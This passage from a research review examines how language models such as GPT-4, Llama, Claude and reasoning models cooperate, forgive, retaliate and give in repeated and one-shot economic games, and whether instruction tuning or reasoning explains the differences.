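Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found almost the opposite behaviour in GPT-4. They ran ten-round games and told the players the length in advance. Players scored 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 0. The options were neutrally labelled F and J. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

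GPT-4 never cooperated with this partner again. A player who cooperates in round 1 and then defects nine times scores 90 and leaves the partner with 10. If the player forgives immediately instead, the player scores 72 and the partner scores 82.

The result held across many changes to the prompt. Akata and colleagues reversed the order of the options, relabelled them, and replaced points with dollars or coins. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations of these changes, both with coins. Cover stories, longer games and an explicit goal did not make GPT-4 more forgiving either. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95 points.

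GPT-4 did begin to cooperate again after a defection when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player could make mistakes. Earlier experiments had found the same effect in people, although in games without a fixed end. In the worked example, this is the case where forgiving can benefit a player, because a partner who defected by accident may be willing to resume cooperating.

GPT-4 seems to have reacted to its partner's defection rather than worked out what the remaining rounds were worth. It did not change its behaviour in the final round, or when Akata and colleagues varied the probability that the game would continue. They point out that constant defection is the equilibrium in a game with a known end, but a player following that equilibrium would also have defected in round 1, before its partner had done anything.

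Even the label "permanent retaliation" goes slightly beyond the evidence. A strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, would produce the same moves against the partner in Akata's experiment. It would switch to defection after round 1 and keep defecting because each defection earns 10 points. The two strategies differ only against a partner that answers defection with defection, because win-stay, lose-shift then returns to cooperation.

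Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. Some faced a version that had to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. These participants reached mutual cooperation with the model slightly more often than the others, but their scores did not reliably differ. Shapira and colleagues later reused the participants' choices to compare base and instruction-tuned models.

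### Why the two results differ

The two experiments present defection in very different ways, which can affect how forgiving a player looks. A hypothetical player might cooperate whenever its partner has defected in fewer than 30% of the rounds so far. Against a partner that defects at random 20% of the time, this player would cooperate in most rounds and look forgiving. Akata's partner defects in round 1 and then cooperates, so its defection rate is 100% after round 1, 50% after round 2, 33% after round 3 and 25% after round 4. The same player would not return to cooperation until round 5, and would look unforgiving in a shorter test.

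The design cannot fully explain the difference, since GPT-4 was still defecting in round 10. The stated goal does not explain it either. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave even though their prompt asked for as many points as possible, while GPT-4 kept retaliating with or without an explicit goal. The models themselves differ, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 behaved differently with identical partners and prompts. Sampling may also contribute to the difference, because Fontana and colleagues allowed some randomness in the answers, while Akata and colleagues always took the model's most likely answer.

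Forgiveness therefore varies between chat models, and even within one model across settings, since a remark about mistakes was enough to reverse GPT-4's behaviour. A useful description of a model's forgiveness has to include how often the partner defects, whether the partner reacts to the model's moves, and what the model has been told about why the partner defected.

### Cooperation without a lasting partner

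Reciprocity depends on meeting the same partner again, so if it explains why a player cooperates, cooperation should fall when partners change every round. People follow this pattern. In a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, participants cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners between rounds.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models on the same game: Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. None of these is a frontier model, although the paper dates from October 2026. In the prompt, they called the options blue and yellow, asked the model to get as many points as possible, and told it that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies.

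Most of the models cooperated far more than people did, and the gap was widest with shuffled partners. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with shuffled ones, and Falcon stayed above 87% in both. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, whereas people cooperated less. Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner, half the human rate, and 50% with shuffled ones.

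These figures are weak evidence about retaliation, because some of the models had almost nothing to retaliate against. Qwen scored 300 points in each condition. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points per round, so a player who always cooperates can reach that total only if the partner also cooperates in all 100 rounds. People in the shuffled condition, by contrast, met defection in roughly seven rounds out of ten. Also, the "shuffled partner" in the model version was an agent without memory rather than a changing group of players. Gao and Raffo appear to have run each model only once per condition, and they report no significance tests.

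The high cooperation rates could also come from a bias toward the first option. Akata and colleagues excluded several small models, including Falcon 7B, because they picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time. Gao and Raffo's prompt lists blue, the cooperative option, first, so a model with this bias would appear highly cooperative. Reversing the order of the colours would test for this.

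In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) compared eight players in a ring, where each had the same two neighbours throughout, with a mixed group where players met at random. Each player chose one action per round, which applied to everyone they met. In the human experiment that Han and colleagues copied, cooperation was higher in the fixed ring, where neighbours can reward and punish each other over time.

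GPT-4 did the reverse, cooperating more in the mixed group, even though players there have little reason to expect the recipient to return a favour. GPT-3.5 failed to build lasting cooperation in the ring and fell into a two-round cycle that people did not show. In larger groups of 25, it cooperated about half the time regardless of how many neighbours it had or how much cooperation benefited them. A model can therefore cooperate at a high or steady rate without reciprocating towards particular partners.

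GPT-4 and Claude, a chat model from the company Anthropic, did react to how much their neighbours cooperated. In a separate test, Han and colleagues gave a model four cooperating neighbours and, after five rounds, made one, two or three of them defect. Both models cooperated at high rates at first, but their cooperation fell almost to zero when three neighbours defected. GPT-4 did not, however, show the human tendency to cooperate more in a lasting relationship. Han and colleagues had also asked the models to emulate people, so the ring results partly reflect the models' failure to predict how people play.

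### Models that write a whole strategy

A model's moves reveal its strategy only for the situations that arise in the game. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies in words, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. The prompts requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each per model and prompt style, and the programs played 1,000-round matches with the standard matrix.

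The neutral strategies were much like the cooperative ones. Both usually cooperated first and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's neutral strategies cooperated in 99% of rounds among themselves but only 42% against aggressive opponents, so they retaliated. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may have a cooperative bias from training, or may not distinguish "neutral" from "cooperative" in this game.

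However, self-interest explains much of the similarity. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points a round against each other, while its aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against the cooperative ones. Something like tit-for-tat is therefore a sensible response to a request for a neutral strategy, even if the model gives no weight to the partner's points.

Willis and colleagues then added noise by reversing each intended move with 10% probability. Noise is a good test of forgiveness because players who respond harshly to accidents soon lose the gains from cooperation.

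| Pair of players | Points per round with noise |
|---|---|
| Two always-cooperate players | 2.89 |
| GPT-4o's cooperative strategies | 2.62 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies | 2.07 |
| Two permanent retaliators | about 1.3 |

*The model results are from Willis and colleagues' basic prompt. The other rows are calculated from the standard matrix.*

By this measure, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies recovered from accidents better than plain tit-for-tat, and Claude's recovered worse. Claude's strategies often compared their running total with the opponent's, which may have prolonged some disputes. Claude's cooperative strategies scored much higher, at 2.51 points, when Willis and colleagues first presented the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. The description of the situation changed how the model dealt with defection,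 as the remark about mistakes did for GPT-4.

### Strategy labels, language and the last round

Researchers can also infer a model's strategy from a record of its moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a classifier on simulated games between players using always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The classifier identified about 94% of strategies correctly when 5% of the moves were random. They then applied it to ten-round games from FAIRGAME, an open-source program in which language models play games in several languages.

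Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). The most common label was always-cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%) and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%). Huynh and colleagues included only games that the classifier labelled with more than 90% confidence, and they added further labels by rule when several strategies fitted.

These shares are weak evidence of how the models play by default. The prompts gave each player a cooperative or selfish personality, so the labels partly reflect the assigned roles. The possible labels did not include permanent retaliation, the strategy that best matched Llama 3 in Fontana's experiment. If two players cooperate for all ten rounds, every strategy that never defects first fits equally well. The paper also contradicts itself on Llama, which its conclusion describes as frequently defecting in every round.

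Language affected play, but Huynh and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how. In their main text, they report that Arabic prompts produced the most constant defection, followed by Vietnamese, but in their appendix they describe English as the most prone to defection and Vietnamese as the most unconditionally cooperative. The difference was clearer in their public goods games, where models with cooperative personalities contributed more often in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points, although Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both.

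In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested four models in five languages and either announced or withheld the number of rounds. They conclude that knowing the number made players more cooperative, except when both had selfish personalities. That would be the opposite of equilibrium play. But they also describe GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more cooperative in English when the number was unknown, so the effect of knowing it remains unclear. The payoffs had a more consistent effect, as all four models defected more when mutual cooperation offered a smaller advantage over mutual defection.

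In Huynh and colleagues' public goods games, players were told there would be ten rounds. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and then fell, much as people's contributions do. Players might have cooperated less because the end was approaching or because others had free-ridden earlier. The steep early drop in the Vietnamese games fits the free-riding explanation better. Comparing round 10 of a ten-round game with round 10 of a twenty-round game, after identical histories, would distinguish the two explanations.

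## Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models

Comparing chat models from different companies cannot show whether their generosity comes from pretraining or instruction tuning, because the companies differ in both. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's frontier models mostly cooperate even in the final round of a repeated game, where people typically cooperate only 10% to 20% of the time. The paper attributes the differences between providers to their tuning procedures, which is plausible, but the companies also train on different text and build models of different sizes. Comparing a chat model with its own base model is cleaner because the two share their pretraining.

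### How approval could change a model's choices

The two steps of instruction tuning are supervised fine-tuning, which uses example replies, and preference training, which uses ratings of replies. During preference training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite the standard result for the second step:

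new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / k)

Here r is the reward for a reply and k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model cooperates half the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the reward for cooperating is one unit higher than for defecting, and k is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², about 7.4, so the model then cooperates 88% of the time. Raters who generally prefer considerate replies could produce that difference in reward even if they never saw an economic game.

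However, the formula doesn't always increase cooperation. If raters prefer the textbook answer, which is to defect, and reward it by one unit more, the same model cooperates 12% of the time. Whether training makes models more or less cooperative in practice is an empirical question.

### An early hint from GPT-3

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 models with and without instruction tuning. They collected short stories structured as economic games, some written by paid writers and some by a language model, and had the models choose between listed actions. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones were more likely to split equally as dictators, to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and to reject stingy offers. The choices of models without instruction tuning changed little with size. They inferred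 that instruction tuning plays a crucial role.

The researchers also had one tuned model, text-davinci-003, advise a character in 36 dialogues. Its first recommendation was cooperative in 29 of them. When the researchers argued against its advice, it changed its recommendation in only 12, and it tended to keep recommending cooperation even after they described the other party as an enemy.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because it is between the trends in two series of models rather than between each tuned model and its own base version. The largest tuned models were also successive releases, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of later training.

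The prisoner's dilemma stories were another weakness. When Chan and colleagues rechecked a sample of the stories written by a language model, they disagreed with the paid reviewers on 85% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Many of the human-written stories that Chan and colleagues rejected described other games, such as the stag hunt, where a selfish player can do best by cooperating. If such stories remained in the test, some of the measured cooperation was not generous.

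### Predicting people with 120 pairs of models

Shapira and colleagues made a much larger comparison, of 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families. They measured how well each model predicted people's choices, not how the model itself played.

Their data contain 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value over time. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's messages about quality. In the third game, players negotiate a price. The rest come from the people who played Akata's ten-round games against GPT-4. These were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

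For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules, the person's role, the history so far and the beginning of an answer that stopped just before the decision word. They read the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If "accept" had 54%, "reject" 36% and all other words 10%, the predicted chance of acceptance was 54/90, or 60%. Within each kind of game, they calculated the correlation between these predictions and what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

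The analysis excluded a pair of models from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons, and the base model did better in 213 of them.

| Human decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
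| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

*Number of model pairs. The first four rows make up the 235 comparisons.*

Tuned models did better where there was no history to take into account. They beat base models by 4.1 to 1 on 2,416 one-shot games and won a majority in each of the 12 game types. They also won by 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. General damage from tuning cannot explain this pattern, because it should have made the tuned models worse everywhere.

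Base models also won in the longer games when both kinds of model received prompts in the same format. A tuned model normally receives its prompt with special markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply, while a base model receives plain text, and this difference might have favoured the base models. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. They also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including one that asked what a human would do and another that assigned a selfish persona.

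The statistical test treats all 235 comparisons as independent, but 97 of them involve models from the Qwen family, which probably have much in common. The result is therefore somewhat less certain than the test indicates. The base models' lead does not depend on Qwen, since they won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the results to training on what raters approve of. People bluff and retaliate in long games, and a model trained this way will assign too little probability to such moves. In the formula above, a retaliatory move with a starting probability of 10% falls to about 1.5% if its reward is one unit lower and k is 0.5. But base models may also be better at continuing a pattern. Someone who has rejected three offers may well reject a fourth, and a model trained only to continue text might predict this without understanding retaliation.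 Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

### Why better prediction does not mean less kindness

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models "normative", meaning that the models predict how people should act rather than how they do act. They describe normative behaviour as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but in their one-shot data they measure it by closeness to Nash equilibrium. Tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with equilibrium play, compared with 0.28 for base models. These two meanings conflict in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where moving closer to equilibrium means predicting more defection.

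The scoring method also doesn't show whether a model predicts too much or too little cooperation. Adding 20 percentage points to every predicted chance of cooperation would leave the model's correlation with human choices unchanged. A tuned model could therefore greatly overpredict cooperation and still score higher than the base model, or score lower without overpredicting it. Detecting a prosocial bias would require comparing the average predicted rate of cooperation with the actual rate.

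Predicting people's moves is also a different task from playing. The standard prompt puts the model in the participant's position, so the probabilities it assigns to each choice could in principle be analysed as its own moves. Shapira and colleagues use them only to measure how well they match human choices, and point out that a model playing the equilibrium would predict people poorly. Their study is strong evidence that tuning changes how models represent human behaviour in games, but it does not show that tuning makes models more generous.

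### Play before and after tuning

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It compared the play of three versions of each: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt stated a 99% chance of another round and asked for the highest long-run payoff.

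In the common-pool game, players can hold back or take more from a shared resource. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. In the assurance game, a joint project benefits the players only if enough of them join. The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma in which players can give up some of their own payoff to give others a larger benefit.

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
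|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

*Cooperation when players could see up to the last 40 rounds. Simple averages over four payoff settings, calculated from the results that Liu and colleagues report.*

Tuned models cooperated less than their base models in all five games and in a trust game, but not in the traveller's dilemma. In that game, each player claims an amount, and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the higher claimant's expense, so each is tempted to undercut the other. Tuned models made higher claims than base models did.

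These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning generally makes models more cooperative. The lower cooperation also doesn't mean that tuned models followed their instructions better. With a 99% chance of another round, players who want points have good reason to keep cooperating, and the tuned groups earned fewer points than the base groups in the public goods and donation games.

Tuned models were also more sensitive to the history of play. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of past rounds models could see from 2 to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points in the final versions. In these model families, most of the change therefore came from supervised fine-tuning on example replies, not from the preference training that researchers usually blame. Liu and colleagues suggest that tuned models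 may withdraw cooperation more readily after a partner defects. Because every player in a group is the same model, such reactions can reinforce each other.

The base models may have cooperated often because they responded weakly to payoffs, however, rather than out of kindness. In the donation game, they cooperated about 54% of the time, close to the rate for random choice, whether a donation created benefits worth 2.4 times its cost or only 1.1 times. Random choice does not explain the 76% and 87% cooperation rates in the last two games, but overall the base models responded less to payoffs than the tuned models did. Tuning may have lowered cooperation in these groups by making nearly indifferent models react to payoffs and partners.

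In one-shot public goods games, the final versions, which had also undergone preference training, contributed about 9 percentage points more than the same models after supervised fine-tuning alone. This lead disappeared in repeated play over 200 rounds. In the other one-shot games, the average differences were small or negative and varied widely between model families.

What a model was tuned for also matters. One of the seven families was built for mathematics, so approval of considerate conversation probably played little part in its tuning. In another family, Liu and colleagues followed seven successive stages of training and found that a later stage, aimed at following instructions, raised cooperation again. "Instruction tuning" covers many different training methods, so an average over seven of them is weak evidence about the effect of another.

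### Altruism in moral dilemmas

Evidence from outside economic games fits the idea of a prosocial bias better. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to emulate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or to advise on them. They compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. They report that the models were more altruistic than the participants in collective action problems, which pit self-interest against the greater good. This extra altruism is a prediction error if a model is supposed to emulate people, but a model giving advice may be recommending that the person do better than most.

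The models also favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did (omission bias), and most tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that these biases in moral dilemmas probably come from fine-tuning for use as chatbots. The extra altruism in collective action problems may have the same source, but that needs to be tested separately.

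### Cooperation triggered by a word

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked for the origin of cooperation inside four instruction-tuned models playing 50-round prisoner's dilemmas. When the actions were named Cooperate and Defect and the prompt asked only for an action, Llama-3 70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round, while the smaller Llama-3 8B nearly always defected.

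The wording affected cooperation more than the payoffs did. With the neutral labels Circle and Square, the three larger models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with the same labels, they cooperated 0% to 39% of the time.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied how the decision forms using the logit lens, which estimates the word a language model would choose if it stopped after a given one of its successive processing layers. In Llama-3 8B, defection was more likely than cooperation through the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer reduced it to 39%. Larger models had a similar late rise but a smaller drop in the last layer. By changing the strength of a single internal signal in Llama-3 8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could move its choice from certain defection to 92%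 cooperation.

They also compared against a base model and concluded that instruction tuning modifies this tendency to cooperate but does not create it. This suggests that the tendency comes from pretraining, where "cooperate" often appears as the name of the decent choice. But that explanation covers only cooperation that depends on the word. It does not explain why GPT-3.5 cooperated in most of Brookins and DeBacker's games, where the options were called A and B.

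### Internal features that change giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of giving in the dictator game in one instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away an average of 46.4 of 100 monetary units, close to the 49.1 it gave when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker. Replacing "generous" with "selfish" in that description lowered the amount to 22.1.

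Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They selected 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one. Some made the model more likely to produce words such as "zero" and "minimal", and others made it more likely to produce "split" and "equal".

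They then tested whether the features affect giving or merely accompany it. While the model processed the generous prompt, they replaced the activity of certain features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this to 328 features that are mostly active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing it to a similar number of features associated with quick judgments reduced giving by only 1.0 point.

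A combined signal built from both groups of features also changed the model's choices without a persona in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened it, the model gave more as a dictator, offered more as a proposer and contributed more to public goods. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its endowment by default, 43.2% with the signal added and 2.8% with it reversed. Its answers to three numerical puzzles without social content barely changed, so the signal did not just raise every number the model gave.

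The default results cast doubt on calling this altruism. A player with a high altruism weight should invest readily in the trust game, because the experimenter multiplies the money. Yet the same model gave away almost half of its money as a dictator and invested only a sixth in the trust game. A habit of splitting equally would explain the dictator gift at least as well. Zhang and colleagues show that particular features can control giving, but they studied only the tuned model, so they cannot say whether tuning created those features or strengthened them.

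### Preferences that a developer can install

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) use "innate" to mean the default preference a model reveals when the instructions leave the choice open. That default could come from any stage of training, so the term does not identify where preferences come from. The study measured attitudes to risk, not to other people.

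Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between portfolios with different returns and risks. For open models, they inferred preferences from logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next word, and treated a larger gap between two options' scores as a stronger preference. For closed models, they used repeated choices. All twelve models were risk-averse, to a degree that varied between developers. Moving an option to a different position could change how much a model valued it, so part of an apparent preference may be an effect of layout.

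Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned one open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. This shows that further training can install an economic preference, and the same approach could presumably set how much weight a model gives to other players' payoffs. It doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning installed the preferences we observe, because Buchanan and Foster trained on an explicit formula, not on human ratings of replies.

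### What tuning can be blamed for

The evidence suggests that tuning changes how models handle games, but not that it consistently makes them kinder. Tuning made open models worse at predicting people in long games and better at predicting them in single decisions. In repeated play among small open models, it mostly reduced cooperation. These findings don't contradict the generous play of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one-shot games, since both the models and the kind of game were different, but they make it unsafe to assume that tuning caused that generosity.

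The question may remain open for commercial models, because outsiders usually cannot access the base versions. Open models allow a cleaner test than any of these studies provides. Researchers could give the base, fine-tuned and final versions of the same model a dictator game with neutral wording and several multipliers, and estimate the gift from next-word probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the final version gave more than the base model at high multipliers, tuning would have increased its altruism. If it gave half at every multiplier while the base model's gifts varied widely, tuning would more likely have taught it a conventional answer.

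## Experiments that vary reasoning and the instructed goal

The same model can cooperate in one experiment and defect in another. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games. In a similar game run by Tewolde and colleagues, it kept its points about 80% of the time. Li and Shirado set no goal and asked for an immediate answer, while Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points and to reason before choosing. Either change could have made GPT-4o less cooperative, so this section starts with experiments that change only one of them.

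### Reasoning before a single choice

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and contribute either all or none of them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and splits them evenly among the four players, so each player receives 50 points from a 100-point contribution. The contributor therefore loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 in total. The prompt explains these rules and states that everything else, including which strategies are preferable, is uncertain.

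When GPT-4o had to write out five or six steps of reasoning before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. Longer reasoning did not restore it, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. In another test, GPT-4o answered first and was then prompted to reflect on its answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. This lowered cooperation by 57.7%. The step-by-step answers had to follow a fixed data format, which might have affected the choices, but the reflection test had no such requirement.

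The arithmetic alone cannot explain the drop. A player who values other players' points more than a third as much as their own should contribute, and careful calculation would only confirm that choice. In one trial, GPT-4o added a selfish goal of its own while reasoning, which suggests what else changed. Its first four steps were to clarify the objective, work out the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, and compare them. The fifth was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had never mentioned self-interest. Li and Shirado describe only this example in detail, so it is unclear how often GPT-4o added such a goal.

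The experiment follows a 2012 study in which Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided quickly contributed more. Other researchers dispute whether this means people are cooperative by intuition and selfish on reflection.

### Reasoning models compared with their counterparts

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, each with one model that answers directly and a reasoning counterpart. They ran every game 100 times per model, again without stating a goal.

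| Pair (direct answer / reasoning) | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

*Average gift as a share of the endowment, and cooperation rates in the two dilemmas, from Li and Shirado.*

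The reasoning model was less generous in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was compared with itself, with reasoning switched on and off, and in the two dilemmas it cooperated almost as much with reasoning as without. The other comparisons are between separate models. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share much of their training because they were released close together, but developers train reasoning models further, and that extra training could itself have changed how they play.

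A model can defect without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 gave away half of its points in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. A habit of splitting evenly would produce this pattern.

The reasoning models look less selfish when compared with humans than when compared with their non-reasoning counterparts. In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini Flash Thinking gave about as much as humans, who give 28% of the endowment on average, while o1 and Claude gave more. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude cooperated far more than the usual human rate of 37%, and the other three reasoning models cooperated less than that rate.

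The remaining three games measure punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model states the lowest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model has given points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can spend 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can spend 6 points to penalise someone who took points from another player, so this game is the closest to judging.

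The reasoning model cooperated less in all four pairs, but it did not always punish less. GPT-4o punished in 13% of trials when it was the victim and in 98% when it was a bystander, compared with 4% and 59% for o1. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less in both situations. DeepSeek-R1 punished less than DeepSeek-V3 as a victim, but slightly more as a bystander. In the ultimatum game, R1 demanded 22% of the sum, compared with 10% for V3.

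### Groups that mix both kinds of model

Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, with every mix from all GPT-4o to all o1. They did not tell the players how many rounds there would be.

Groups of four GPT-4o players kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of four o1 players cooperated about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and the o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to be what a whole group gained beyond its endowments, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so four players contributing in all ten rounds would add 4,000.

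In groups of two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o cooperated less over time and o1 somewhat more, so the two models reacted to each other. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in their group because they free-rode on GPT-4o's contributions. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall, and o1 would have earned more in a group where everyone contributed.

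o1's behavior does not fully match equilibrium play either. In further one-shot trials, it cooperated more when Li and Shirado gave players larger endowments. Larger endowments multiply every payoff by the same amount, so free-riding remains the best choice for a player who only wants points.

### Free-riding where players can punish

People often sustain contributions by punishing free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do the same, using a design that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006.

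Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player does the following:

1. It joins one of two groups, only one of which allows rewards and punishments.
2. It decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions to each group by 1.6 and divides them equally among that group's members.
3. If it joined the group with sanctions, it receives 20 more tokens and can spend them on other members. One token buys either a reward of one token or a punishment of three.

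If all seven join the group with sanctions and contribute everything, each earns 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if they all contribute nothing. The prompts require a decision and a justification, but were deliberately written without a goal.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of contributions at 5 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
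| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

*From Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who count a contribution of 5 tokens or less as free-riding. The human average in the 2006 experiment was 18.3.*

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four types by how their contributions changed over time. The four models without special reasoning training became increasingly cooperative. The contributions of o1-mini fell towards zero as it left the group with sanctions. At low and medium reasoning, o3-mini contributed about the same amount whatever happened in the game. Both o3-mini at high reasoning and o1-preview swung between cooperating and defecting.

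The average contribution of o3-mini rose with each reasoning level, which does not fit the idea that more reasoning always means less cooperation. But at the highest level it earned only 37 tokens a round, less than it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, probably because contributions were unstable and punishment was frequent. That result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run.

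GPT-4o contributed steadily in this repeated game with sanctions, even though it had to justify its decisions, whereas step-by-step reasoning sharply reduced its contributions in the one-shot game. Repetition and sanctions may explain the difference, because they give a self-interested player some reason to contribute. Human players punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished.

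The models' written justifications match their behaviour. Models that increasingly free-rode referred more often to equilibrium play and to benefiting from others' contributions. For example, o1-mini explained that contributing nothing maximises its own payoff, although the prompt, as in the one-shot game, had not asked it to maximise its payoff. A model may therefore assume a selfish goal when the prompt sets none, and play accordingly.

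### Roles and social settings in early prompts

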